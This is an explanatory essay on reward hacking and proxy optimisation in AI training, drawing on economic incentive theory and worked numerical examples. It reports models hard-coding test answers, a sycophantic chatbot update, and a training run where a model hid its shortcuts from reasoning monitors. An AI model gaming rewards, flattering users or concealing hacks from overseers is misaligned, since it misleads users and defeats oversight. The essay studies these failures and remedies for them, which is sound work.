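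*Better Call Reward* (2026) gives an example from a model being trained for legal reasoning. Over three early checkpoints, the average reward rose from −0.350 to −0.342 and then −0.088, while the number of correct answers on 84 questions kept out of training fell from 42 to 37 and then 28. A developer who kept the checkpoint with the highest reward would have kept the least accurate of the three. Eighty-four questions is a small test, but the decline continued. By the end of training, accuracy on a set of 320 questions was 43 points lower than before training.

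A company could look for the same sign in best-of-n by generating 64 answers to each of 200 questions and finding the highest scorer among the first 1, 4, 16 and 64. Experts would then audit the selected answers without knowing how many each was chosen from. If the audited quality levels off at 16 while the score keeps rising, the company has no reason to generate the other 48.

The experts need to see winners rather than a random sample of answers. With the invented reward model, 300 random answers would probably include no faulty scores, whereas 300 winners, each the best of 1,000, would include about 190.

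Picking the n with the best audited result also selects by a noisy score, so the company should check its choice on new questions. Gui and colleagues set a limit on n using half of their data and tested it on the other half. In the six troubled combinations, the limit raised correctness by about 9 points compared with always choosing from 32.

Even a careful check covers only the range of n that the company tried. With the invented reward model, quality is still rising at 100 answers. A company that checked up to 100, found nothing wrong and then moved to 10,000 would lose the whole gain.

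## Training or paying for a high score

Unlike choosing among a model's answers, training it on a score changes what it writes later, just as paying workers by results changes how they spend the day. If the measured component M competes with the omitted component N for time, attention or computing power, the score may rise because N has fallen. This is substitution, in which effort moves from N to M because only M counts towards the score.

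### A budget of ten

Suppose a coding agent has 10 units of effort to divide between passing tests (M) and keeping its code readable (N). The result is worth √M + √N to the company, so each extra unit of either adds less than the one before.

| Effort on tests (M) | Effort on readability (N) | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

An agent in the first row neglects the tests, and its work improves when it moves four units of effort to them. Past that even split, each further unit makes the work worse. By M = 9 the whole improvement is gone, and the tenth unit lowers quality by another 0.84. The score rises by one with every unit, so it doesn't show whether the agent is improving or getting worse. A company that audited the work only at M = 1 and M = 5 would conclude that more training was a good idea.

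If value were M + N, as in Barr's full income, every row would be worth 10 and moving effort would do no harm. The table shows a loss because passing more tests can't fully make up for unreadable code. Similarly, more pay probably wouldn't fully make up for losing the last free hour of the week for most people.

### Why a good correlation gives no protection

Suppose three agents have budgets of 4, 10 and 16, and each starts by dividing its effort evenly. The company then trains each agent on M alone until the agent puts all its effort into the tests.

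| Budget | M and N before | Value before | M and N after | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 and 2 | 2.83 | 4 and 0 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 5 and 5 | 4.47 | 10 and 0 | 3.16 |
| 16 | 8 and 8 | 5.66 | 16 and 0 | 4.00 |

Before training, the correlation between M and N is exactly 1, but training doubles every score and lowers every agent's value by 29%.

The correlation was so high because the agents differed only in their budgets, and a bigger budget raises both components. The reward changes how an agent divides its budget, which had never varied, so the old data contained no information about the effect of changing it. Similarly, pay and working conditions tend to rise together across workers but not across the jobs open to one person.

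Checking the ranking again after training wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the scores still rank the three agents correctly. To find it, the company would have to compare each agent's work after training with its work before.

### Paying for one task among several

Economists studied this problem long before anyone trained a chatbot. In the 1980s, the standard theory of pay treated a job as a single task. In that theory, a bonus made people work harder, and its main drawback was that it exposed them to risk, since their results depend partly on luck. The theory predicted far more performance pay than employers actually used. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explained the gap by treating a job as several tasks. A factory that pays by the piece may get more pieces of lower quality. If inspectors guarantee the quality, it may get badly maintained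 machines instead. Critics of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores feared that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing and teach the basic skills in the test instead.

In the model, a worker divides effort among tasks at some personal cost, and the employer pays a fixed sum plus a bonus on whatever it can measure. Suppose it can measure M but not N, and the worker puts some effort into both. The best bonus per unit of M is then

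bonus = (b_M − d × b_N) / (1 + krσ²)

Here b_M and b_N are what an extra unit of each component is worth to the employer, and d is the amount of N the worker gives up for each extra unit of M. The denominator accounts for risk, where r is the worker's dislike of it, σ² is the noise in the measurement, and k reflects how steeply the worker's costs rise. With no noise, and with b_M = 10 and b_N = 8, the best bonus is 6 if each unit of M displaces half a unit of N, and 2 if it displaces a whole unit. If work on M helps with N, so that d is −0.5, the best bonus is 14, which is more than an extra unit of M is worth by itself.

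So how strongly to reward an easily measured task depends on how the reward affects the tasks nobody can measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom concluded that an employer should often pay a fixed wage, even with a perfect measure of M and a worker who doesn't mind risk. They assume that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus, and that an hour on one task tires them as much as an hour on the other. Suppose a worker will readily do 10 units and divide them as the employer asks. With the values in the first table, the employer gets 4.47 under a fixed wage. Any bonus on M, however small, leads the worker to put all the effort into M. If the bonus also raises total effort to 14 units, the employer gets √14, or 3.74. Total effort would have to double to 20 units for the bonus to do as well as the fixed wage. And if the product is worthless without N, no bonus on M is worth paying.

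Pay in some industries fits this. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research showing that franchisees face strong incentives, while managers of identical company-owned shops get no performance pay. Franchisees own their businesses, so they would lose money by neglecting them. Other theories could also explain the pattern.

The closest AI equivalent of a fixed wage is to leave a score out of training altogether. The model then keeps its existing habits, which may include writing fairly readable code because much of the code it learned from was readable. But the advice to use a fixed wage is harder to follow in AI. An employee on a fixed wage already knows how to do the job, while a developer who stops training on tests loses much of the improvement in the model's ability to program.

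### The angle between the measure and the goal

In 1989, according to a newspaper report that Holmstrom and Milgrom cite, a school in South Carolina caught a teacher giving her pupils the answers to a state test. She had found a way to raise test scores without teaching the pupils anything, which is different from moving effort from one part of teaching to another.

The economist George Baker dealt with both problems at once in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002). List every kind of effort a worker could make. Let f be the list of how much a unit of each adds to the employer's goal, and g the list of how much it adds to the measure. Both lists are vectors, which means they can be drawn as arrows, and the angle θ between the arrows is given by

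cos θ = (f · g) / (|f| × |g|)

where f · g is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |f| and |g| are the lengths of the arrows. An angle of 0° means that the measure rewards each kind of effort in proportion to its real worth. At 90°, chasing the measure does nothing for the goal. If risk is no concern and the cost of each kind of effort is half its square, the employer can obtain at most a share cos²θ of the gain that a perfect measure would give.

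Suppose an agent can work on making code function, on making it readable, or on hard-coding the answers that the tests expect. Each unit of effort on either of the first two adds 1 to the company's value, and hard-coding adds nothing, so f = (1, 1, 0). If only work on making the code function raises the test score, by 1 per unit, then g = (1, 0, 0). The angle between f and g is 45°, and the company can get half of the possible gain. If a unit of hard-coding also raises the score by 2, then g = (1, 0, 2). The angle rises to 72°, and the company can get only a tenth of the possible gain. To get that, it must cut the strength of the incentive from 1 to 0.2. If it left the incentive at 1, the effort would cost 2.5 and produce a value of 1.

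If a long g makes the measure very sensitive, an employer can offset this with a smaller bonus, but no bonus can change the angle. Baker also warned against judging a measure by its correlation with the goal, since events that nobody controls may drive both. For instance, easy programming tasks raise both test scores and code quality, but we can't tell from that correlation how extra effort to pass the tests affects the code.

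The same geometry applies to training. A small training step moves a model's parameters roughly in the direction that raises the reward fastest. The step improves the full objective if that direction is less than 90° from the one that would raise the full objective fastest, and worsens it if the angle is more than 90°. The angle can change as training makes the model more capable. A weak model may be unable to hard-code the answers, so only honest work raises its score, while a stronger model may be able to raise its score either way.

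Researchers can't calculate the angle for a full objective that nobody has written down, but they can measure the pressure on particular traits. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. Such measurements would give researchers a shared way to compare and test the qualitative arguments that now dominate the discussion.

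### Attributes left out of the reward

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general version of the budget example. In their model a person cares about L attributes of the world but can mention only some of them, J, in the reward given to a robot. They make these assumptions:

- The person's utility is continuous and goes up whenever any attribute goes up.
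- Resources are limited, and more of any attribute uses up more of them.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible level.
- The reward is continuous, rises with every attribute it mentions, ignores the rest, and never changes.
- The robot keeps going until the reward approaches the highest feasible level, or grows without limit if there is no highest level.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the reward is at its lowest level there. If a missing attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise one that the reward includes. That would increase the reward, so the state wouldn't be final.

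That need not be a disaster. In the budget example, the lowest level of N is 0, and the company still gets 3.16. The second theorem concerns when the outcome can be arbitrarily bad. For any level of utility, however low, and any reward that leaves something out, the robot will end at or below that level if one of the missing attributes can fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this always holds if, for every level of utility, the feasible states with at least that utility form a compact set, and that it can fail otherwise. Compact means, loosely, that going far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable.

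The sum M + N doesn't meet this condition. If M + N can be at most 10, an agent can keep exchanging N for M for ever, even with N far below zero, while the total stays at 10. A negative N could mean that the agent leaves the code worse than it found it. The condition does hold if value is −e^(−M) − e^(−N). M = N = 5 is then worth about −0.01, while M = 20 and N = −10 is worth about −22,000. More generally, the condition holds whenever M and N contribute separately to both value and resource use, each further unit of an attribute takes at least some fixed minimum of resources, and the value gained per unit of resources falls steadily towards zero as an attribute increases.

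Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends articles or videos. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. If the designers reward only the first two, and the system starts at levels of 1, 1, 7 and 7, value starts at 16. It could rise to 20 along the way, with all four at 5, but it ends at about 14, with diversity and well-being at zero. They simulated rewarding each possible pair of attributes, and value eventually fell below its starting level in every case.

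Their result shows what a fixed reward does if nobody intervenes, and the same paper also considers robots whose objective people keep revising.

### Money as a means

Money is a means to an end, so a measure based on it can go wrong even if it leaves nothing out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies a reward that gives the goal its full value but also gives some credit for getting closer to it.

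Their mathematical example has three states, which can be pictured as a freelance worker waiting for a job, working, and taking a holiday. A week of waiting is worth 0, and a job offer arrives in one week out of 100. A week on the job is unpleasant, worth −1, but pays for a week's holiday worth 100. After the holiday, the worker goes back to waiting. The worker could also stay in the job week after week and never take the holiday.

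With ε as the weekly chance of an offer and R as the worth of the holiday, the best plan is to take the job for a week and then go on holiday. On average it yields

ε(R − 1) / (1 + 2ε)

which is about 0.97 a week. Now suppose an AI system manages the worker's time with a reward that is correct except that it scores a week of paid work at 2 instead of −1. Staying in the job for ever scores 2 a week, while the plan with the holiday scores only 1. The system therefore keeps the worker in the job permanently, which is really worth −1 a week, the worst possible result. An error equal to 3% of the holiday's worth is enough.

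Marklund and colleagues proved that, in this example, any fixed degree of confusion between means and ends, however slight, leads to the worst result if the prize is large enough and the chance of reaching it small enough. They expect similar trouble elsewhere when the best states are hard to revisit and a system can stay indefinitely in unrewarding states that lead towards them.

Reward models can pick up this confusion from people. Someone comparing two short clips of a robot will probably prefer the one in which it seems about to succeed, but the usual method of fitting a reward model assumes that people judge only what happens in the clips. Marklund and colleagues showed that if the clips are single steps from the same situation, and the data are unlimited, the method produces a reward equal to the prospects of each state, not its immediate worth. They cite a 2018 experiment with the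 video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which a player must climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a learned reward reached the top of the ladder and stayed there.

The theorem covers only the three-state example, and the paper describes its definition of confusion as probably too strict for real cases. Still, this fault needs a different response from the one an omission needs. Adding the holiday to the reward wouldn't help, because the reward already includes it at its full value.

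### How much a designer would have to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, the same three researchers, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), then asked how much information a safe reward must contain. They consider an agent that knows its environment and chooses whatever maximises a fixed reward. The reward is "consequentialist", meaning that it depends only on outcomes and not on how the agent brings them about. They call a result catastrophic if its value is below a threshold between what an untrained system would achieve and the much lower value of pursuing an arbitrary goal with great skill. For example, an untrained robot falls over, while a very capable robot with an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world.

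They proved that avoiding catastrophe requires at least

information in the reward ≥ D / p

where p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome, averaged over possible environments. D is large if pursuing an arbitrary goal almost always ends badly. The division by p reflects the need for a contingency plan. A designer who describes one safe outcome has achieved little if the agent turns out to be unable to reach it, so the reward has to identify many others.

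The size of the bound depends heavily on the figures. If the threshold is 0.5, an arbitrary goal yields 0.001 on the same scale, and p is one in a million, then D is about 4 bits and the reward needs at least 4 million bits, or only half a megabyte. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single outcome for a coding agent, including all its future logs and requests, might take terabytes, and that a contingency plan might have to list millions or billions of outcomes. Nobody has measured either number for a real system.

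The proof also assumes that knowing how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. A second version of the theorem allows groups of equally good outcomes, but knowing how good one group is still reveals nothing about the others. People generalise much more freely. Anyone who learns that the company objects to changes in the O'Briens' records could guess that it would also object to deleted invoices.

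A further theorem, called "Goldilocks' Law", is more hopeful. Under a mild condition, some reward with arbitrarily little information can still produce better results than an untrained system, as long as the agent optimises it only to a limited extent. Similarly, the budget example shows a gain at M = 5 and a loss at M = 10.

### Taxpayers move the other way

When a government taxes measured income, people gain by keeping it low, so they tend to shift from M to N. A model trained on a score shifts the other way.

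Suppose a worker can choose between a job that pays 60,000 and one that pays 55,000 but has a shorter commute, which is worth 4,000 to them. Without a tax, the first job is better by 1,000. With a 30% tax on pay, the first job is worth 42,000 and the second 42,500, because the shorter commute isn't taxed. The worker therefore takes the second job. Their money income before tax falls by 5,000, but their full income before tax falls by only 1,000.

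David Powell and Hui Shan estimated how strongly Americans respond in this way in *Income Taxes, Compensating Differentials, and Occupational Choice* (2012). If workers keep a 10% larger share of extra pay after tax, they move to jobs with wages about 0.3% higher. For someone earning $50,000, that is $150 a year. The effect is in the predicted direction but small, perhaps because changing occupation is slow and costly.

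A statistician who uses taxed income to estimate full income will tend to underestimate it for people who have shifted toward untaxed forms of income. But a developer who judges a model by the reward it was trained on will tend to overestimate how well it meets the full objective. After the tax or the training, the earlier relationship between the measure and the full quantity is no longer a reliable guide.

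### Poverty scores in Colombia and Indonesia

Benefits also favour people who look poor on the official measure. Colombia used a poverty score based on household interviews to decide who qualified for many social programmes. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2011), by Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover, traces how people learned to manipulate the score. At first, some local politicians timed the interviews to suit local elections. Soon after the central government gave local officials the scoring formula, many more households scored just on the eligible side of the cut-off than just beyond it. This gap was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive. The manipulation was closer to a teacher handing out answers than to a worker choosing a shorter commute, because nobody had become any poorer.

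Indonesian households responded much less. In *The (Lack of) Distortionary Effects of Proxy-Means Tests* (2020), Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues describe an experiment in which the government added questions about flat-screen televisions and mobile phone SIM cards, in randomly chosen provinces, to the census of 25 million households it used to target benefits. Six months later, households in those provinces reported fewer televisions than households elsewhere, though the difference later disappeared. Actual ownership of SIM cards didn't change. Television sales didn't change either, so some households had apparently hidden a television rather than gone without one.

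The two countries differ in who could manipulate the score and what they knew. Colombian officials had the formula, handled many households and could win votes by helping them. An Indonesian family could only guess whether owning a television affected its score, and would have had to give up a television it enjoyed.

AI training resembles the Colombian case more closely, but it is worse in that training can raise a model's score even if the model has no information about how the reward works. The model makes many attempts, and the training algorithm reinforces whatever scored well, including behavior that did so for reasons nobody has noticed.

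### A chatbot that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that the new version was sycophantic. It praised poor ideas, and OpenAI found that it could also validate doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update within days.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained what had gone wrong with the update. Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This feedback is useful because a thumbs-down often means that something is wrong with an answer, but people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the influence of its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

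This fits the budget example fairly well, with users' immediate approval as the measured component and whether the advice serves them later as the omitted one. A little more weight on approval might have improved a rather stiff chatbot. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, so nobody can say exactly how much of the effect came from the buttons.

The company's checks left out much the same thing as the new reward. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update based on the good results and later called that the wrong decision.

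### Penalising what a model writes about its shortcuts

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to see how a model reached its result. Reading the reasoning is especially useful for detecting reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the developers didn't intend, such as hard-coding the expected answers.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any product, in which a penalty for such shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent during training. Solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common, according to a passage from the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

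As a rough illustration, suppose the model took 100 shortcuts early in training and mentioned about 89 of them. If the number of shortcuts then rose by 26%, the model would take 126 by the end and mention about 80. The number it didn't mention would have roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46. Someone who counted only the hacking terms would have seen an improvement even though the model was taking more shortcuts.

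In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty, rather than training in general, caused the silence about hacking. But this was a single small run, and the size of the effect could be quite different in a large model.

The penalty damaged a measure that had been fairly good. At the start, the written reasoning revealed almost nine in ten of the shortcuts, so an auditor could have learned a lot from it. Like the households that hid their televisions, the model could lower the measure by hiding its shortcuts, without taking fewer of them. Training gave it no reason to prefer the harder response, which was to stop taking shortcuts.

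### Where the assumptions fail in practice

The most pessimistic of these results assume a fixed budget, but training also makes models more capable. Suppose training raises an agent's budget from 10 to 25 and lowers the share spent on readability from a half to a fifth. Readability (N) stays at 5, M rises to 20, and value rises from 4.47 to 6.71. An even split of the larger budget would have raised value further, to 7.07, but the training was still worthwhile. Substitution does the most harm once a model has little left to learn and can raise its score only by giving something up.

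Omitted qualities also often affect the score. An agent that writes very tangled code will eventually have trouble changing it and will then fail tests. In the formula for the best bonus, d becomes negative when the code is bad enough, so training on tests would itself keep readability from falling to zero. Flattery has no such limit, at least while users keep giving it a thumbs-up.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the robot pursues the reward to the end. Real training runs stop earlier, often because of cost, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that quality usually rises for a while before it falls. How far N can fall also depends on what the agent can access. An agent that can only suggest changes to a file can do limited damage before a programmer reads them. If the same agent can write to the customer database, N can fall much lower, so access may matter as much as the reward does.

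Developers also revise rewards, as OpenAI's withdrawal of the update shows, but they can react only to harm they notice. Sycophancy was obvious to many users within days, while unmentioned shortcuts are harder to see.

The economic models differ from AI because a person can change behavior as soon as the incentive ends. A teacher who loses a bonus for test scores can go back to teaching essays the next morning. A finished AI model usually receives no reward while people use it, but it keeps the habits it learned in training until someone retrains it or restores an earlier version. Marklund and colleagues leave open when a system that receives no reward during use is safe.

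## Choosing a remedy

OpenAI withdrew its flattering update only after it had reached users. Developers who want to prevent such harm can choose from several remedies, most of which economists have tried in some form on money income. Each remedy relies on knowledge that the proxy doesn't provide, and usually fails when that knowledge is wrong or out of date.

### Measuring more

The obvious response to an omission is to estimate the missing item and add it to the measure, which economists call imputation. For example, a statistician can add the rental value of a home to its owner's income. Even a rough estimate helps. Suppose M and N are uncorrelated and have equal variances, and the statistician's estimates account for a share R² of the variation in N. If the estimates are unrelated to M and to their own errors, the correlation of the new measure with full income is

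√((1 + R²)/2)

This is 0.71 with no information about N and 0.87 when the estimates capture half of its variation.

Imputation needs a price for the missing item, and the resulting figure can be awkward to act on. For example, a pensioner who owns a valuable house might owe tax on 12,000 of imputed rent without receiving any of it in cash.

The AI version is to add another grader, or a rubric that covers what the tests leave out. If people only read the score, a grader helps whenever it picks up some of N without adding too much noise. Training on the score is harder, because the model may learn to raise the grader's score without doing better work. Baker's angle between the measure and the goal shows how much this can matter. Suppose effort on making code work and effort on readability are each worth 1 per unit, and padding the code with useless comments is worth nothing. With a score based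 on tests alone, the company gets half of the possible gain. Adding a perfect readability grader gets it all of the gain. But if the grader also gives 2 points for each unit of padding, the goal is f = (1, 1, 0), the measure is g = (1, 1, 2), and the share falls to a third. The company would do better without the grader whenever a unit of padding earns more than about 1.4 points.

Even a large reward model can fail in this way. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) used a large reward model to represent what people really want from a chatbot, and a smaller one as the proxy. They had hoped to train a chatbot directly on the large model to find the best achievable result, but dropped the idea because, with enough training, the chatbot could exploit that model too.

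A company should suspect its new grader if the readability score keeps rising while independent reviewers see no improvement in readability.

### Using traits that are hard to change

A government can base a benefit on something people can't easily alter, such as age or disability. The economist George Akerlof analysed this approach, called tagging, in 1978. An alternative is a simple negative income tax, which gives everyone a basic amount and recovers the cost by taxing what they earn. Slack (2016), in *Essays on Categorical and Universal Welfare Provision*, summarises Akerlof's result that tagging gives the neediest people more than a simple negative income tax would, without high tax rates on extra earnings.

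Suppose 10 people in 100 can't work and the other 90 earn 20 each. Paying 10 to everybody costs 1,000, which takes a tax of 56% on total earnings of 1,800. Paying 10 only to those who can't work costs 100, which takes a tax of less than 6%. These figures leave out any effect of the tax on how much people work. Including it would favour tagging even more.

The test for disability will make mistakes. If it rejects 2 of the 10 who can't work and accepts 9 of the 90 who can, then 9 of the 17 recipients don't need the benefit (errors of inclusion), and two people who do need it have nothing to live on (errors of exclusion). A stricter test makes fewer errors of inclusion but more of exclusion.

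In Slack's model, if the disability test wrongly rejects some people, the best policy always includes a payment to everyone. If recipients can work and keep the disability benefit, adding that benefit to the universal payment is worthwhile only when the test does better than chance. If the government can stop recipients from working, adding it is worthwhile even when the test is useless, because the only applicants able to work are those who would have earned little anyway. The model assumes that applying is no burden, but in practice long forms and suspicious officials deter some of the people the benefit is meant for.

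Tagging has only a partial counterpart in AI. A company can base how closely it supervises an agent on whether the agent can write to the customer database, rather than on its test score. Training the agent on the tests doesn't change that access. The company will still supervise some careful agents needlessly and miss some careless ones that do damage by another route.

However, tagging can't supply a reward, because if training can't change a trait, every attempt gets the same reward for it and the training algorithm has nothing to reinforce. The best a developer can do is choose measures that are hard to raise dishonestly, for instance by keeping the tests where the agent can't read or edit them. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, object that this treats behaviour as either fixed or freely changeable, when people can change most things with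 some effort.

The sign of failure, as in Colombia, is an unlikely number of cases just on the favourable side of the line. A company might notice, for example, that its teams have begun to split one agent into several, each with slightly too little access to need supervision.

### Letting choices reveal what is hidden

In Slack's model, the ban on working sorts applicants without anyone examining them. *Transfers in Cash and In Kind* (Currie and Gahvari, 2007) traces the general idea to Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser, who argued in 1982 that a government can give a benefit a drawback that deters people who don't need it more than it deters people who do. The drawback might be low quality, a small quantity, a long application or a requirement to work.

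Suppose a government has 1,000 to give to 20 poor people whose time is worth 10 an hour, but can't tell them apart from 80 others whose time is worth 20. If it offers cash to anyone who asks, all 100 people ask and get 10 each. If it offers 50 to anyone who queues for three hours, the poor come because they gain a net 20 each, and the others stay away because they would lose 10. The poor are better off than with the open offer, but they spend time worth 600 in the queue to get the 1,000.

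The queue selects people whose time is worth little to them, and they aren't always the people with the lowest full incomes. The Browns have a higher full income than the Adamses, but they would probably find it easier to spare three hours because they work short weeks. Requiring people to give up free time can therefore favour households that have a lot of N. It can also exclude people who are too ill to queue.

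Benefits in kind, such as basic housing, can sort applicants without a queue if only needy people want them. Recipients must not be able to resell them, because a benefit that can be resold is as good as cash. Currie and Gahvari doubt that this sorting is the main reason governments give benefits in kind. They think the leading explanation is that taxpayers care about what the poor consume, especially when parents are choosing for their children.

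A developer can offer an agent a similar choice. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 if its code change passes the tests, 0 if it fails, and 0.6 if it hands the task to a programmer. An agent well trained on this reward will hand over every task where its chance of passing is below 60%. The developer can then learn something about the task from the agent's choice that it could not otherwise see in advance.

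The agent's choice to keep a task or hand it over is informative only about what the reward eventually checks. If the tests miss security holes, the risk of creating one gives the agent no reason to hand over a task. The arrangement also takes up programmers' time. It is failing if the agent passes fewer than 60% of the tasks it keeps, or if it passes most of the tasks it would have handed over when told to attempt them anyway.

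### Limiting the push on the proxy

Another remedy, suggested by the rise and fall of quality under best-of-n, is to stop optimizing the proxy before it becomes unreliable. Laidlaw and colleagues worked out a version of this for training. They start from a base policy, which is how a system behaves before it is trained on the proxy. They call a reward a correlated proxy if its correlation r with the full objective is above zero for the situations and actions that the base policy produces. They say reward hacking occurs when a system trained on such a proxy does worse on the full objective than the base policy did.

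This standard is lenient. In the budget example, an agent that goes from one unit of effort on tests to eight raises the value from 4.00 to 4.24. It misses about half of the possible improvement, but this doesn't count as reward hacking because the value still rose.

Laidlaw and colleagues proved that

gain in F / σ_F ≥ (1/r) × [gain in M / σ_M − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

where σ_F and σ_M are the standard deviations of the full objective and the proxy under the base policy. The last term, χ² (chi-squared), measures how far the new behaviour has moved from the old. For each situation and action, take how many times more common it is under the new policy than under the base policy. Then average these ratios over the new policy's behaviour and subtract 1. Unchanged behaviour gives zero.

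Suppose r is 0.71 and training raises the proxy by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the full objective rises by at least 0.41 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the lower bound is negative, so the full objective may have fallen. The developer should therefore train on the proxy minus a penalty of σ_M × √(1 − r²) × √χ², which shrinks as r rises.

The same inequality applies to best-of-n. With normally distributed scores, χ² is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), and an r of 0.71 guarantees some improvement up to n = 12. Quality may keep rising well beyond that, but the correlation alone no longer guarantees any improvement.

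Developers usually apply a KL penalty, which averages the logarithm of the same ratios and is therefore much weaker against rare, extreme answers. Kwa and colleagues' loophole with answers scoring above 1,000 had a KL divergence of only 0.013. But it made those answers a million times more common, so χ² is about 1,000, and the new penalty would far outweigh the gain in score unless the proxy were almost perfect.

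A penalty that compares only actions can miss large changes in outcomes. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a simulated system that doses insulin for people with diabetes. If it gives slightly less each time, each decision changes only a little, but the patient's blood sugar ends up far outside the healthy range. They therefore penalise changes in the situations a system reaches as well as in its actions, and train a second network to estimate the size of the change.

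They tested this in five settings. In a traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed, and self-driving cars learned to block the slip roads so that cars already on the motorway went faster. The proxy for managing a pandemic omitted the political damage some decisions cause, and the one for diabetes put too much weight on the price of insulin. The fourth setting was the chatbot with two reward models. In the fifth, a small game, a robot that should have been watering tomatoes got credit for standing in a sprinkler, where every plant looked watered. The table gives the true reward, and higher is better.

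| Setting | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tried |
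| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In every setting, training without a penalty was worse than not training at all. The χ² penalty prevented this, and in the traffic and diabetes simulations it produced about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulation it produced only 11%, perhaps because the best policies there look very different from the base policy. For the chatbot, its advantage over the usual KL penalty was small.

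These results overstate how well all the penalties would work in practice, because each figure uses the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, which a developer can't see. The formula for the strength depends on r, which could be estimated by auditing the base policy's behaviour. The guarantee also covers only behaviour that the base policy sometimes shows. None of the three agents with different budgets in the example had ever put all its effort into the tests, so the perfect correlation between M and N guaranteed nothing. The penalty is too weak if audited quality drops below that of the base policy, and probably too strong if neither the score nor the quality changes.

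### Holding the rest steady, or revising the reward

A penalty on all change also discourages useful change. A factory that pays by the piece can protect quality more directly by refusing to pay for pieces that fail inspection. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analysed a similar remedy in their model of a robot with an incomplete reward. The robot must keep every omitted attribute at its starting level. If the reward values the other attributes correctly given those levels, every gain in reward is an equal gain for the person.

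It is hard to protect a large set of things that nobody has listed. Limiting an agent's access protects some of them. An agent that can edit the report but not the customer database can't remove the apostrophes from customers' names, even if the company never imagined that it might. But limiting access can't protect the report's readability, because the agent has to edit the report.

Holding things steady also rules out worthwhile trade-offs. In the budget example, an agent that must keep nine units of effort on readability stays at a value of 4.00 instead of reaching 4.47.

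The other remedy in the same paper lets the person inspect the results at regular intervals and then send a new reward or switch the robot off. This doesn't help against the worst possible robot, which might ruin an omitted attribute for a negligible gain in reward, so the person does best to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it reduces an omitted attribute only as much as it must to raise the rewarded ones.

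The person should then reward the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the extra value from a little more of an attribute divided by the extra resources it uses. Value is certain to rise as long as the robot moves only a short way between inspections. In the budget example, the sensitivity of the tests is 1/(2√M). Sensitivity starts at 0.50 for tests and 0.17 for readability, so the company should reward passing tests. The company should stop when effort reaches five units on each, because the two sensitivities are then equal.

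Using both remedies leads to the best possible result in the model, provided that value shows no increasing returns and each further unit of an attribute uses at least as many resources as the last. At each inspection, the person rewards the most and the least sensitive attributes and holds the others steady. The recommendation system, for example, starts at 1 for advertising revenue, 1 for engagement quality, 7 for diversity and 7 for well-being, a total of 16. If the person rewards revenue and diversity and holds the other two steady, revenue and diversity both move to 5 and the total rises to 18. Doing the same with engagement and well-being raises it to 20, the maximum.

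At every inspection, the designers must judge how much each attribute matters, including community well-being, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe as extremely hard to measure. They need a sound opinion about well-being, but not a formula that a training algorithm could use. In AI development, this means auditing the omitted qualities between rounds of training and keeping each round short enough that little can go wrong. If an audit finds that an omitted quality has fallen a long way, the inspections are too far apart. The robot must also leave people free to change its reward.

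### Designing for the response

Companies that score people often keep the rule secret and refit it when behaviour changes. As Björkegren and colleagues point out, each new fit responds only to the last round of gaming, so the process may never settle. Secrecy also conflicts with the growing demand that people be able to find out how an algorithm judged them. Björkegren and colleagues instead designed a rule on the assumption that everybody would know and respond to it.

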